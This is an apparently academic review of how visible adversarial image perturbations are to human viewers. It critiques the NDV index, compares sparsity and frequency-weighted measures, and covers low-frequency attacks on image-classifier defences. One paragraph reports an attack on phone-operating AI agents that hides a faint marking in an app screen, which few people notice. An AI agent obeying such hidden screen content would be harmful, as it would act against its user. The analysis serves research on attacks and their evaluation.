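Most people who see an attacked image have no original to compare it with. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation by showing eight people one picture at a time and asking whether it was original or modified. They saw 50 unaltered photographs and 50 images from each of four attacks. P2FA and GI-FGSM change pixel values directly. DiffAttack uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The paper's own method, LTA, uses part of the image generator Stable Diffusion to compress the photograph into a short code, then alters the code and decodes it.

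The root-mean-square changes below, in brightness steps, follow from the average PSNR that Shaar and colleagues report for images made using a ResNet-50 network.

| Pictures | Judged original | PSNR | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.5% | – | 0 |
| DiffAttack | 57.0% | 23.31 | 17.4 |
| GI-FGSM | 19.2% | 25.86 | 13.0 |
| LTA | 19.0% | 22.26 | 19.7 |
| P2FA | 11.5% | 26.92 | 11.5 |

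P2FA made the smallest change by L2 norm, but people detected it most often. They detected DiffAttack least often, although its change was about 50% larger. The four PSNR values were in the same order for the other two networks the researchers used to make images, so the mismatch does not depend on the choice of ResNet-50.

LTA's changes are so large partly because compressing and decoding a photograph alters it even without an attack. That step alone produced a PSNR of 25.98, a root-mean-square change of about 12.8 steps, which is more than the whole P2FA perturbation.

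Participants in Shaar and colleagues' study noticed something in a good share of DiffAttack's images. They called 57.0% of these images original, whereas people who could not tell them from unaltered photographs would have done so 91.5% of the time. That is a fairer comparison than the 50% chance level the researchers give, which makes DiffAttack look completely successful. Because the study had only eight participants, the researchers treat its results as a rough indication.

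*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks at the same budget of 16/255. Ten people each saw 40 images and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. This is good evidence that equal budgets can produce unequal visibility. The percentages measure how visible each attack was relative to the others, not how often people detected it, because all 40 images were perturbed and picking 20 forces the average to 50%. Participants had been told that only half were perturbed. In a separate test at the same budget, which mixed perturbed and clean images, people identified 42% of the images from one of the two least-noticed attacks.

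Within a single method, a smaller budget still makes perturbations harder to notice. In that second test, the share identified fell from 42% to 27.4% when the budget dropped from 16/255 to 8/255. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) perturbed photographs of faces, and volunteers identified the perturbed image 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and 35.0% at 4/255, a rate the paper treats as chance. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, found that people almost always missed the weakest perturbations but caught stronger ones, of about 4/255 to 8/255, somewhat consistently. Together with the panda, these studies suggest that ordinary attack noise starts to become visible around the standard budgets. They do not establish a single threshold, because the pictures,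 attacks and tasks differed.

People can miss an attack even when they can compare the image with the original. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a machine-learning background viewed pairs of clean and attacked images, in which the attack altered only a patch. They identified the attacked image in 94.5% of pairs for an older method and 4.2% for a new one designed to hide the patch.

Studies of single images need a way to separate detection from general suspicion. *SCOOTER* (2025) proposes a standard procedure in which every participant sees real and attacked images and rates, on a five-point scale, how confident they are that each one has been modified. A participant's ratings of the real images serve as a baseline. Researchers mix in six attention checks and exclude anyone who fails two or more.

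Even in this procedure, researchers tell people to look for alterations, which ordinary users have no reason to do. *When Agents See Differently* (2026) tested a faint marking at the top of a phone app's screen, part of an attack on AI agents that operate phones. None of the 186 people who looked at screenshots noticed it unprompted, and 88.7% reported nothing unusual. After the researchers told them where to look, 37.1% still could not see it, and about 21.5% could see it only by zooming in or turning up the brightness. Nine other people completed a task in the app on their own phones without noticing the marking, though two could faintly read it once they knew where it was.

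## Correcting for concentrated changes with the Normalized Disturbance Visibility index

Turning a 7 by 7 black square white in a 224 by 224 colour image and moving every value in it by 8/255 have almost the same L2 norm, 12.12 and 12.17. Most people would spot the square immediately and might miss the fainter change. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024), a paper mainly about the wavelet analysis of attacks, raises this objection to L2 and proposes the Normalized Disturbance Visibility (NDV) index as a correction:

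NDV = 1000 · ‖δ‖₂ / (‖δ‖₀ + c)

The constant c is tiny and only prevents division by zero when nothing has changed, so the calculations below omit it. A higher NDV should mean a more visible change. The white square scores 1000 × 12.12 / 147 = 82.5. The change to every value scores 1000 × 12.17 / 150,528 = 0.081, about a thousand times less.

If k values change and their root-mean-square change is r, the L2 norm is r√k and the index is 1000r/√k. The index therefore rises as the typical change gets larger and falls as more values change.

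The L2 norm can understate how visible a concentrated change is. In the experiment by Sen and colleagues, a small box on the cat became noticeable at less than a third of the L2 norm that a much larger box needed, so at equal L2 norms the small box would probably have been easier to see.

### The evidence for the index

The 2024 paper supports the index with three sets of example images and no human study. These can show that changes with equal L2 norms may look different, but they are weak evidence for this formula. Dividing by the square root of L0 would also rank the white square above the faint change, by a factor of 32 instead of a thousand, and only measurements of what people see could show which factor is closer.

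Zhang, Zeng and colleagues use the index again in *A frequency-driven black box adversarial attack method* (2026), a later article on the same attack. In the abstract, they say they verified the index's advantage over traditional norms, but they don't mention human viewers.

When an attack changes nearly every value, the index adds no information to L2. L0 is then close to the number of values in the image, so NDV is the L2 norm times a constant, which is 0.00664 for 150,528 values. One ImageNet result in the 2024 paper has an L2 norm of 12.53 and an NDV of 0.084, and multiplying that norm by the constant gives 0.083. The score also shrinks as the image grows, because the L2 norm is divided by the number of values. Moving every value by 8/255 gives an NDV of 0.57 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.081 on an image with 150,528 values.

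The index also conflicts with SSIM, on which identical images score 1. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* reports an NDV of 0.092 and an SSIM of 0.78 for the Boundary attack, which starts from a heavily altered picture and moves it towards the original. The Square attack, which tries random changes to square regions, has an NDV of 0.153 and an SSIM of 0.94. The Boundary attack is therefore less visible by NDV but more distorting by SSIM. This conflict does not prove NDV wrong, because SSIM failed one of Sen and colleagues' comparisons and so is not a reliable standard.

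Sen and colleagues' medians allow a more direct test, because two just-noticeable changes to the same photograph should have equal scores. The table gives the larger score divided by the smaller, so 1 is ideal. It also includes the 4-norm, (Σδᵢ⁴)^(1/4), for comparison.

| Two just-noticeable changes | L2 | NDV | 4-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat: 8 by 12 pixel box, 101 by 101 pixel box | 3.5 | 30 | 1.1 |
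| Panda: 96 scattered pixels, FGSM noise | 3.9 | 237 | 1.4 |
| Panda: central 101 by 101 square, whole picture | 4.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

NDV does better than L2 on the last pair. On the other two it corrects in the right direction, but so strongly that it ends up much further from the ideal than L2, which it is meant to replace. Three pairs from two photographs are too few to determine how strong the correction should be, but they suggest that dividing by the full L0 is too much.

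### Adding to a change can lower its score

Suppose an attacker changes a 50 by 50 pixel patch, which has 7,500 values, by 0.1 each. The L2 norm is 0.1 × √7,500 = 8.66, and the NDV is 1.15. If the attacker also changes the other 143,028 values by 1/255 each, the L2 norm rises slightly, to 8.79, but L0 rises to 150,528. The NDV therefore falls to 0.058, a twentieth of what it was, even though the patch is still there and the rest of the picture has changed too.

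The other values would each have to move by about 0.46, nearly half the full brightness range, before the index returned to 1.15.

When k values have already changed by a root-mean-square amount r, changing one more value lowers the NDV if the new change is smaller than r√(2 + 1/k), which is about 1.41r for large k. An attacker trying to minimise NDV therefore has a reason to keep spreading changes of the same strength across the picture.

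The index also gives very high scores to tiny changes. Changing one value by 0.1 produces a score of 100, while changing all 150,528 values by 0.1 produces a score of 0.26, a ratio of 388. Yet many participants in Sen and colleagues' study never noticed when only one value had changed.

NDV halves when a change of fixed strength covers four times as many values, which also conflicts with experiments on spots of light. *Spatial summation in the human fovea* describes Ricco's law, under which a uniform spot with four times the area needs only a quarter of the intensity to be detectable, as long as it stays below a critical size. Beyond that size, enlarging the spot still makes it easier to detect, but by less.

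These examples violate monotonicity. A cost measure is monotone if it never gives δ′ a lower cost than δ when δ′ moves every value at least as far as δ does, in the same direction. Every Lp norm is monotone.

Monotonicity is slightly too strict a requirement for a measure of visibility, because a change to the panda's central square was easier to notice alone than as part of a change to the whole picture. Such a measure might reasonably allow a small drop in this case, but it should not allow a twentyfold drop after an addition that leaves the patch's edge almost intact.

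Ignoring very small changes when computing L0 does not close the loophole, because an attacker can make changes just above the cutoff. If L0 excludes changes of 1/255 or less, the attacker can change the other values by 2/255, and the NDV is still only 0.061.

### Separating size from concentration

NDV combines the size of a perturbation with its concentration, which is how much of the change falls on a few values. Adding a faint background to a patch increases the size and reduces the concentration. Both responses are sensible, but the drop in concentration outweighs the increase in size in NDV.

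Research on sparse signals treats concentration as a separate quantity. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) tests fifteen measures against six criteria. One criterion requires sparsity to fall when every value rises by the same amount, and another requires it to stay the same when every value is multiplied by a constant. A measure that meets the second criterion can't serve as a cost by itself, because making a perturbation ten times stronger would leave the score unchanged.

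Only the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, met all six criteria. For a perturbation, put the absolute changes in order from smallest, a₁, to largest, a_d. Then

G = 1 − 2 Σ (aₖ / ‖δ‖₁) · (d − k + ½) / d,

where ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes. G is 0 when every value changes equally and approaches 1 when a single value in a large image changes. The 50 by 50 patch has a Gini index of 0.95, which falls to 0.52 when the other values move by 1/255. If they move by only a millionth, the Gini index stays at 0.95, while NDV still falls to 0.058.

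That sensitivity comes from L0. Hurley and Rickard object that L0 counts an infinitesimal value the same as a large one, which makes it unsuitable for noisy data. Saving an attacked picture as a JPEG can slightly alter a large share of its values, and so change L0 for reasons that have little to do with the attack.

Reporting L0 and L2 separately, instead of dividing one by the other, avoids rewarding an attacker for adding to the perturbation, because neither number can fall when the attacker does so. The white square has an L0 of 147 and an L2 of 12.12, so a reader can see that the change is concentrated. However, the two numbers do not always rank two attacks, because one attack may have the lower L2 and the other the lower L0.

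Another option is to limit both the total change and the largest single change. In *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested how much this weakens attacks. They gave three attacks a fixed L1 budget, capped how far any one value could move, and ran them on six ordinary networks. For each of the 18 combinations of attack and network, they found the tightest tested cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success rate.

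All 18 caps were 32/255 or lower, and the median was 8/255. At these caps, the median attack kept 97% of its success, while the typical largest change fell by 80%. In one ImageNet setting, a cap of 4/255 reduced the success rate from 89.0% to 85.0%.

Capped attacks might look less concentrated only because they use less of their budget. Shirian and colleagues checked this by comparing capped and uncapped perturbations with the same L1 norm. They measured spread by effective support, ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂², which equals k when k values change by equal amounts. In the same ImageNet setting, the cap reduced the median largest change from 0.457 to 0.016 and raised the median effective support from 215 to 1,770.

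An attack has to stay within the cap while it searches. On CIFAR-10, one attack succeeded 92.2% of the time when it did so, but only 46.7% when the researchers clipped its finished perturbations to the same cap.

For ordinary networks, a benchmark could exclude large single-value changes and still find most of the successful attacks. The results varied more for adversarially trained networks. In two of eight settings, no cap on the size of these changes kept 95% of the attack's success, so a cap in those settings would make the network look more robust than it is under the L1 budget alone.

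Effective support is less sensitive to small changes than L0, but substituting it into NDV would not fix the index. Adding 1/255 to the rest of the picture raises the patch's effective support from 7,500 to about 22,260, and the modified index still falls from 1.15 to 0.39. Shirian and colleagues report their measures of concentration separately. Across their attacked ImageNet images, LPIPS, a learned image distance, tended to rise with the largest single change (a rank correlation of 0.34) but to fall as the most-changed 1% of values took a larger share of the total (−0.30). They conclude that these associations do not define a single perceptual score for concentration, and they did not test viewers.

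### Higher exponents and local blocks

A norm with an exponent above 2 gives extra weight to large changes, and changing more values never lowers it. When k values change equally, the 4-norm is the L2 norm divided by the fourth root of k, so it makes a similar but much milder correction than NDV. The white square scores 3.48 and the 8/255 change to every value scores 0.62, a ratio of 5.6 compared with a thousand under NDV. Adding 1/255 around the 50 by 50 patch raises its 4-norm very slightly.

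Vision research gives some support for exponents in this range. *Summation of perceptual cues in natural visual scenes* reports that, in many studies of people detecting combined striped patterns, the contributions of the parts add up with an exponent of about 3 to 4. This is consistent with the 3-norm performing well among Sen and colleagues' candidates. The support is indirect because models of this kind add up responses in the visual system rather than differences between pixel values. *Area summation in human vision at and above detection threshold* examines a version in which each response well above threshold grows as the 0.4 power of the stimulus before the summation.

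Neither the 4-norm nor NDV depends on where the changes are. If the 49 white pixels are scattered across a black picture, both scores stay the same. NDV therefore doesn't measure whether a change forms a patch, although patches were the reason for proposing it.

Measures over local blocks include some information about position. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018) moves a square window across the image to form groups of pixels, and penalises perturbations using the L2 norm of each group. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) uses ‖δ‖₂,₀ to count the groups that contain any change, and also limits the largest single change. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also reports the number of changed blocks.

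The table compares three changes to a black 224 by 224 image, divided into 196 blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. All three have an L2 norm of about 12.1.

| Change | NDV | Blocks changed | Sum of block L2 norms | Largest block L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White 7 by 7 square inside one block | 82.5 | 1 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| 49 white pixels, each in its own block | 82.5 | 49 | 84.9 | 1.73 |
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.081 | 196 | 170 | 0.87 |

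Counting blocks or adding up their norms gives the square the lowest score, which is the opposite of what NDV is meant to do. These measures suit attacks that try to confine their changes to a few regions. To penalise concentration, an evaluator could use the largest block norm, which is also monotone. It gives the square the highest score and separates it from the scattered pixels.

The result depends on where the square falls on the grid. If the square covers the corner where four blocks meet, its largest block norm can drop from 12.1 to 6.9. Overlapping blocks, which *Structured Adversarial Attack* allows, reduce this effect.

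Even the largest block norm does not depend on how the changes are arranged within each block. A uniform brightening of 8/255, coin-toss noise of the same strength and the faint letter A all give every block an L2 norm of 0.87. None of these measures captures how quickly the perturbation varies from one pixel to the next, which is needed to tell the three apart.

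## Perturbation energy in the frequency domain

In the earlier examples, the 8/255 brightening doesn't vary across the picture, the letter A changes sign only at its outline, and the coin-toss noise may change sign at any pixel. Spatial frequency measures how rapidly a pattern varies across an image. Stripes that repeat ten times across an image have a spatial frequency of 10 cycles per image. In an image 224 pixels wide, the limit is 112 cycles, because each cycle needs at least one light pixel and one dark one.

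### Splitting a perturbation into waves

The Fourier transform expresses a perturbation as a sum of waves, each with its own frequency and direction. Every wave has a coefficient, a complex number whose magnitude is the wave's strength and whose phase fixes the position of its peaks. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) uses cosines alone, so its coefficients are ordinary numbers. For a row of N values, numbered from 0, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, give the formula as

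c_k = λ_k Σ δₙ cos((2n + 1)kπ / 2N), with λ₀ = √(1/N) and λ_k = √(2/N) for k > 0.

The coefficient c₀ is the average change times √N. Cosine k completes k/2 cycles along the row. To transform a picture, a program applies the formula along the rows and then down the columns, one colour at a time.

Here are two perturbations of a row of four pixels:

| Perturbation | L2 | L-infinity | c₀ | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ |
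|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, a, a, a) | 2a | a | 2a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (a, −a, a, −a) | 2a | a | 0 | 0.77a | 0 | 1.85a |

The norms are equal, but the coefficients are at opposite ends of the spectrum. The DCT puts 85.4% of the alternating pattern's energy in c₃ and the other 14.6% in c₁, because none of the DCT's four cosines matches the pattern exactly. The Fourier transform puts all of the energy in the highest frequency, because the wave at that frequency has the same alternating pattern.

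### The total is the squared L2 norm

The energy of a perturbation is the sum of its squared coefficients. By Parseval's theorem, this sum equals the perturbation's squared L2 norm whenever the transform is orthonormal, meaning that its wave patterns each have an L2 norm of 1 and are all perpendicular to one another.

To prove it, write the patterns as the rows of a matrix U, so that c = Uδ. Orthonormality means that UᵀU is the identity matrix. Then

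Σ c_k² = cᵀc = δᵀUᵀUδ = δᵀδ = ‖δ‖₂².

The same steps work for the Fourier transform, with complex conjugates added. In the example, 0.59a² + 3.41a² = 4a², the square of 2a.

An attack that minimises total frequency-domain energy is therefore an ordinary L2 attack. The brightening, the noise and the letter A all have an energy of about 148 on a 224 by 224 colour image, whichever orthonormal transform an evaluator uses. Many software libraries leave out the scaling that makes the Fourier transform orthonormal, which makes the energy of an image this size 50,176 times too large but does not change percentages of the total energy.

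The frequency domain adds information only when someone reports the energy band by band, weights some bands more than others, or limits the energy in a band. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem this way to study how image corruption affects models that answer questions about pictures. It splits the squared error of each corruption by frequency band, and the errors in the bands add up to the total.

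### Weighting the frequencies

A frequency-weighted norm multiplies each coefficient by its own weight before taking the L2 norm:

‖δ‖_W = √(Σ w_k² |c_k|²).

Suppose slow waves have a weight of 1 and fast waves a weight of 0.25. The flat change (a, a, a, a) still has a norm of 2a. With the Fourier transform, the norm of the alternating change falls from 2a to 0.5a. With the DCT, if c₀ and c₁ count as slow, it falls only to 0.89a, because c₁ keeps its full weight. Some papers apply the weights to the squared coefficients instead, which makes the Fourier norm of the alternating change a. A published weight is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also states the transform and whether the weight applies to the coefficients or their squares.

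The changes allowed by an L2 budget ε form a ball, which extends the same distance in every direction. With weights, the limit along wave k is ε/w_k, so the ball becomes an ellipsoid, longer in the directions with smaller weights. In the Fourier version of the example, a budget of 0.2 allows a flat change of 0.1 per pixel or an alternating change of 0.4. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) weights input features instead of frequencies, which gives each feature its own limit.

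Attacks can still use projected gradient descent when the permitted set is an ellipsoid. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) derives the step that returns an oversized perturbation to this set. For an orthonormal transform, the step divides each coefficient by 1 + 2λw_k², so coefficients with large weights shrink the most. λ is chosen so that the result lies on the ellipsoid's boundary.

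To compare a ball with an ellipsoid, Kouni and colleagues match their budgets by giving them equal volume. If two of four waves have a weight of 1 and the other two have 0.25, an ellipsoid with the same volume as an L2 ball of radius ε extends ε/2 along the first two and 2ε along the others. Equal volume therefore does not ensure equal visibility or equal L2 norm. Attacks that Kouni and colleagues built on one ordinary ImageNet network fooled other networks 74.5% of the time on average, compared with 33.6% for AutoAttack, but this comparison depends on matching the budgets by volume.

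Unlike Lp norms, frequency-weighted norms are not monotone. With the Fourier weights above, the change (a, 0, a, 0) has norm 1.03a. Darkening the other two pixels by a produces the alternating pattern (a, −a, a, −a), whose norm is only 0.5a. This drop is better justified than the similar drops in the NDV index, because the darker pixels cancel the average brightening. Whether it makes sense depends on whether slow changes matter more than fast ones. This is an assumption unless the weights come from measurements, such as those of human vision.

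### The largest change is not preserved

Parseval's theorem applies only to the L2 norm. The flat change above has an L-infinity norm of a, but its largest Fourier coefficient is 2a. The change (2a, 0, 0, 0) has an L-infinity norm of 2a, but all its coefficients have magnitude a.

The gap grows with image size. On one colour channel of 224 by 224 pixels, brightening every pixel by 4/255 gives a Fourier coefficient of 3.5, while turning one black pixel white gives coefficients of magnitude 0.0045. Measured by the largest Fourier coefficient, the faint brightening is almost 800 times larger than the single-pixel change, but the single-pixel change is 64 times larger in the pixel L-infinity norm. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) compares attacks under limits on each measure on CIFAR-10 and finds that the Fourier-limited attacks concentrate their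 changes more on the object in the picture.

Perturbations with the same L-infinity norm can therefore have very different amounts of energy at low frequencies. In white noise, such as the coin-toss noise, each value is independent and averages zero, so every coefficient has the same expected energy. On a 299 by 299 image, the lowest 128 by 128 DCT coefficients are 16,384 out of 89,401, so they contain 18.3% of the noise's energy on average. A uniform brightening with the same L-infinity norm has all its energy in one coefficient, and a smooth gradient has nearly all of it in a few.

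The usual L-infinity attack step also moves energy between frequency bands. It takes the sign of the gradient at each pixel and changes every value by the same amount. If an attacker first restricts the gradient to a single low-frequency sine wave, taking signs turns it into a square wave. About 81% of the square wave's energy is at the original frequency, 9% at three times that frequency and 3% at five times. Maiya and colleagues note that their frequency-limited attack leaks energy into other frequencies under an L-infinity budget but not under L2.

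Measuring a perturbation's spectrum is therefore safer than relying on its name. Bucarelli and colleagues found that the names of two of their noise types did not match their spectra, and used the measured spectra in their analysis. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) likewise plots energy against frequency to check that each attack stayed in its intended band.

### Shares of energy depend on the cut-off

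The band energy of a perturbation is the sum of |c_k|² over the frequency coefficients c_k in a chosen band. The high-frequency share is the energy above a chosen cut-off divided by the total energy.

*SRAP* (Cho, Ko and Kang, 2026) uses this share to design perturbations that protect photographs of faces from face-swapping software. It divides the perturbation into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, applies the DCT to each block and adds up the energy over all blocks and colours. It counts a coefficient as high-frequency if its value in the standard JPEG table is 40 or more. The table's 64 numbers set how coarsely the JPEG image format rounds each coefficient.

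Across ten photographs, 42.12% of the energy of an ordinary PGD perturbation was high-frequency. Cho and colleagues then used singular value decomposition to write each colour channel of the perturbation as a sum of 512 simpler patterns, ordered by strength. The strongest 50 patterns held 83.17% of the energy, of which 31.24% was high-frequency. The energy in the other 462 was 93.12% high-frequency. Discarding those 462 patterns removes about 16 high-frequency units and only one low-frequency unit out of every 100 units of energy.

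These figures support the claim that the weaker patterns are mostly fine detail, but they are poor evidence that the original perturbation is especially high-frequency. In the standard JPEG table, 41 of the 64 values are at least 40, so white noise would have a share of 64.1%, well above the perturbation's 42.12%. Shuffling the perturbation's pixels would bring its share close to white noise's without changing any Lp norm.

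Maiya and colleagues use 8 by 8 blocks too, but they number the 64 coefficients in the zigzag order of JPEG files and call numbers 33 to 63 high. The two rules give the following shares:

| Perturbation | High share, JPEG value of 40 or more | High share, zigzag 33 to 63 |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 64.1% | 48.4% |
| Vertical stripes one pixel wide | 92.2% | 0% |
| Horizontal stripes one pixel wide | 82.1% | 82.1% |

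The zigzag order sorts coefficients roughly by the sum of their horizontal and vertical frequencies. The coefficient for the finest purely horizontal variation is number 28, so this rule counts the finest vertical stripes as entirely low-frequency. Either rule is a valid convention, but shares computed under the two rules can't be compared with each other.

A share of the energy also doesn't show how large the perturbation is. The complete SRAP method, which discards the weaker patterns and also leaves 70% of pixel positions unchanged, had a PSNR of 37.00 on one face dataset, against 32.43 for an earlier defence called FaceShield with the same L-infinity budget of 12/255. SRAP's perturbations therefore had about a third as much energy as FaceShield's, so its better image-quality scores can't be credited to the change in frequencies alone.

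### Spectra with more than two bands

A radially averaged power spectrum gives more detail than a single energy share. It groups Fourier coefficients into rings by their distance from zero frequency, √(u² + v²), where u and v are the horizontal and vertical frequencies, and plots the average |F(u, v)|² in each ring. Averaging combines all directions, so vertical and horizontal stripes of the same width have the same spectrum.

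Shaar and colleagues plotted this spectrum for 100 images and found that perturbations from their attack, LTA, were more concentrated at low frequencies than those from any attack they compared it with. Yet people in their viewing study detected LTA images about as often as GI-FGSM images. LTA's perturbations also had a larger L2 norm, so the result does not isolate the effect of frequency. It is still a reason not to use the shape of a spectrum as a measure of visibility.

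Some researchers add up the energy in each ring instead of averaging it. Outer rings contain more coefficients, so white noise has a rising spectrum with summing and a flat one with averaging. For white noise at frequencies up to 112 cycles per image, the band from 56 to 112 contains 75% of the energy if the rings are summed, but makes up 50% of the area under the curve if they are averaged.

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as summing power in one passage and averaging it in another. It reports that perturbation power rises towards high frequencies, but if it summed, white noise would show the same rise. The ambiguity matters less for the paper's main comparisons, which use the same procedure for every network.

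Those comparisons covered networks trained to match activity in different regions of the human visual cortex, along with control networks. Shao and colleagues attacked each network with PGD at 4/255 and divided the perturbation energy into octaves, bands whose upper limit is twice the lower. Networks whose perturbations had a larger share of their energy between 28 and 56 cycles per image tended to be more robust (a rank correlation of 0.98). The correlation was negative for the bands from 56 to 112 cycles (−0.81) and from 7 to 14 (−0.67). A single cut at 28 cycles would have merged the two upper bands and hidden the difference between them. The correlations don't establish that these frequencies cause robustness, and when Shao and colleagues trained networks to rely on the 28 to 56 band, robustness did not improve.

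Bucarelli and colleagues similarly find that, with four frequency classes instead of two, much of what earlier papers called high-frequency falls in the middle bands. They convert images to greyscale before computing spectra, so their spectra can miss colour changes. For example, raising red by 0.1 and lowering green by about 0.051 leaves the usual greyscale value unchanged, so this perturbation would have no energy in their spectra.

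Other papers report the spectra of whole pictures instead of perturbations. *FeatureLens* (2025) uses low-, middle- and high-frequency energy ratios to detect attacked images, since a detector has no original to subtract. These spectra don't measure the perturbation's energy, because the energy of x + δ is not the energy of x plus the energy of δ. If a coefficient of the original is 1 and the perturbation changes it by −0.1, the picture's energy at that frequency falls from 1 to 0.81, although the perturbation's own energy there is 0.01. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) examines the outputs of attacked networks that enlarge images, and reports that high-frequency power rose sharply for two designs and dropped at most high frequencies for a third.

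Even when the original image is available, a single energy share can miss how the change is distributed across frequencies. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) examines Glaze and Nightshade, two tools that alter artworks to disrupt image generators. Glaze raises the spectrum smoothly, while Nightshade adds more energy at both low and high frequencies.

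### What each transform loses about position

Fourier magnitudes contain no information about where in an image a perturbation is. Moving a patch of noise from the sky to the grass changes only the phases of its Fourier components, so the energy in each frequency band stays the same, even though the grass's texture masks the noise and makes it harder to see.

The Fourier transform also treats a picture as if it repeated, with the right edge joined to the left. For the ramp (−3, −1, 1, 3), the jump from 3 back to −3 puts 20% of the energy in the highest frequency. The DCT treats the picture as if it were mirrored at each edge, which avoids the jump, so its highest-frequency coefficient holds only 0.5% of the energy.

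A block DCT preserves the position of each block unless the evaluator adds the blocks together, as Cho and colleagues do. But it distinguishes low frequencies poorly. The slowest non-constant cosine in an 8-pixel block completes half a cycle, equivalent to 14 cycles across a 224-pixel image. A wave of three cycles per image is nearly constant within each block, so the transform assigns most of its energy to zero frequency, as it would for a uniform brightening.

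Wavelets use small patterns for fine detail and large ones for coarse detail. The simplest wavelet transform, the Haar transform, splits the values into neighbouring pairs and computes (first + second)/√2 and (first − second)/√2 for each pair. The differences form the finest band, and the transform repeats the procedure on the sums. It is orthonormal, so Parseval's theorem applies. For the change (2a, 0, 0, 0), the only non-zero difference in the finest band belongs to the first pair, which locates the change to within two pixels.

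However, Haar band energies depend on how the perturbation aligns with the pixel pairs. The pattern (a, a, −a, −a) has no energy in the finest band, because the values within each pair are equal. Shifting it by one pixel with wrap-around gives (−a, a, a, −a), which has all its energy in the finest band. The shift doesn't change the pattern's Fourier magnitudes.

Kouni and colleagues use overlapping Gabor patterns, which are short waves confined to a region of the image. These patterns describe position, frequency and direction together, but they outnumber the pixels and are not orthogonal. The sum of squared coefficients is therefore only guaranteed to lie between two fixed multiples of the squared L2 norm, so even without weighting it can rank two perturbations differently from L2.

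## Perturbations of equal norm in different frequency bands

A norm budget limits a perturbation's size but not its frequencies. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019), Sharma, Ding and Brubaker tested how much the choice of frequencies matters under a fixed L-infinity budget. They used 1,000 photographs, each 299 by 299 pixels, from a 2017 contest between attacks and defences at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

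### Attacks on the NeurIPS 2017 defences

Sharma and colleagues restricted each perturbation to chosen frequencies with a mask, which sets the other DCT coefficients to zero before the inverse transform turns the rest back into pixels. They applied the mask at every step of the attack and once more at the end. One mask kept low frequencies, another middle frequencies, a third high frequencies, and a fourth a random selection.

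The low-frequency mask beat the other three in every setting. The main control in the experiment was that masks of the same size kept about the same number of coefficients. Restricting an attack might help it simply by leaving fewer directions to search, but then a random selection of frequencies should have helped as much as the low ones, and it did not.

At the size used for the detailed comparison, the low-frequency mask kept the first 128 of 299 frequencies in each direction, or 18.3% of the coefficients. These include waves of up to 63.5 cycles per image, which is high for a band labeled "low". The band from 28 to 56 cycles that Shao and colleagues linked to robustness lies inside this range.

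Sharma and colleagues used the momentum iterative method, which is similar to PGD but carries part of each step's direction over to the next. This method had won the contest's attack track. They built perturbations on one set of networks, using the contest's limit of 16/255, and tested whether these perturbations also fooled six other networks. One was NASNet, an ordinary network, and another was adversarially trained. Each of the other four put the preprocessing step from one of the contest's top four defences in front of the adversarially trained network. The four steps were a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of geometric transformations, and median smoothing.

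The table gives success rates after ten attack steps, averaging the published rates for the five defended networks.

| Networks used to build the perturbation | Ordinary target, all frequencies | Ordinary target, low only | Defended targets, all frequencies | Defended targets, low only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary | 30% | 27% | 9.7% | 18.2% |
| Three ordinary | 70% | 65% | 20.6% | 45.2% |
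| One adversarially trained | 7.9% | 39% | 7.0% | 35.8% |
| Three adversarially trained | 19% | 62% | 13.2% | 57.6% |

Removing more than four fifths of the frequencies from the perturbations made the attack much stronger against the defended networks. The denoiser, the contest's winning defence, did worst in this comparison. Perturbations generated from three adversarially trained networks fooled it 5.8% of the time when they used all frequencies and 60% of the time when they used only low ones. The 60% rate was the same as for the adversarially trained network without the denoiser.

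Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defended networks were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones. This fits the last two rows, where the gaps are 3 and 4 percentage points, but it is too strong for perturbations built on ordinary networks. When perturbations were built on three ordinary networks, the defended networks failed 45.2% of the time, compared with 65% for the undefended one, so the defences still gave some protection.

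Restricting perturbations to low frequencies can also weaken an attack. The restriction slightly reduced success when the attacker built the perturbations on ordinary networks and aimed them at an ordinary network. It also weakened attacks on NASNet by an attacker with full access to it. The restriction most likely helped against adversarially trained networks because their training had removed many of the weaknesses at other frequencies but left those at low frequencies, so much of an unrestricted perturbation had little effect.

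The experiment fixed only the largest change, so some of the difference between masks may come from differences in L2 norm.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, restricting the attack to low frequencies brought no advantage. With full access to an adversarially trained network and a budget of 8/255, the attack's success rate fell steadily as the mask kept fewer low frequencies, from 54.6% with all 32 in each direction to 26.5% with four. These rates appear to include the network's ordinary error rate of 12.9%. If so, the attack added 41.7 percentage points of error with every frequency available and 13.6 points with one coefficient in 64, so the low frequencies alone still produced about a third of the effect.

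### Visible changes inside the budget

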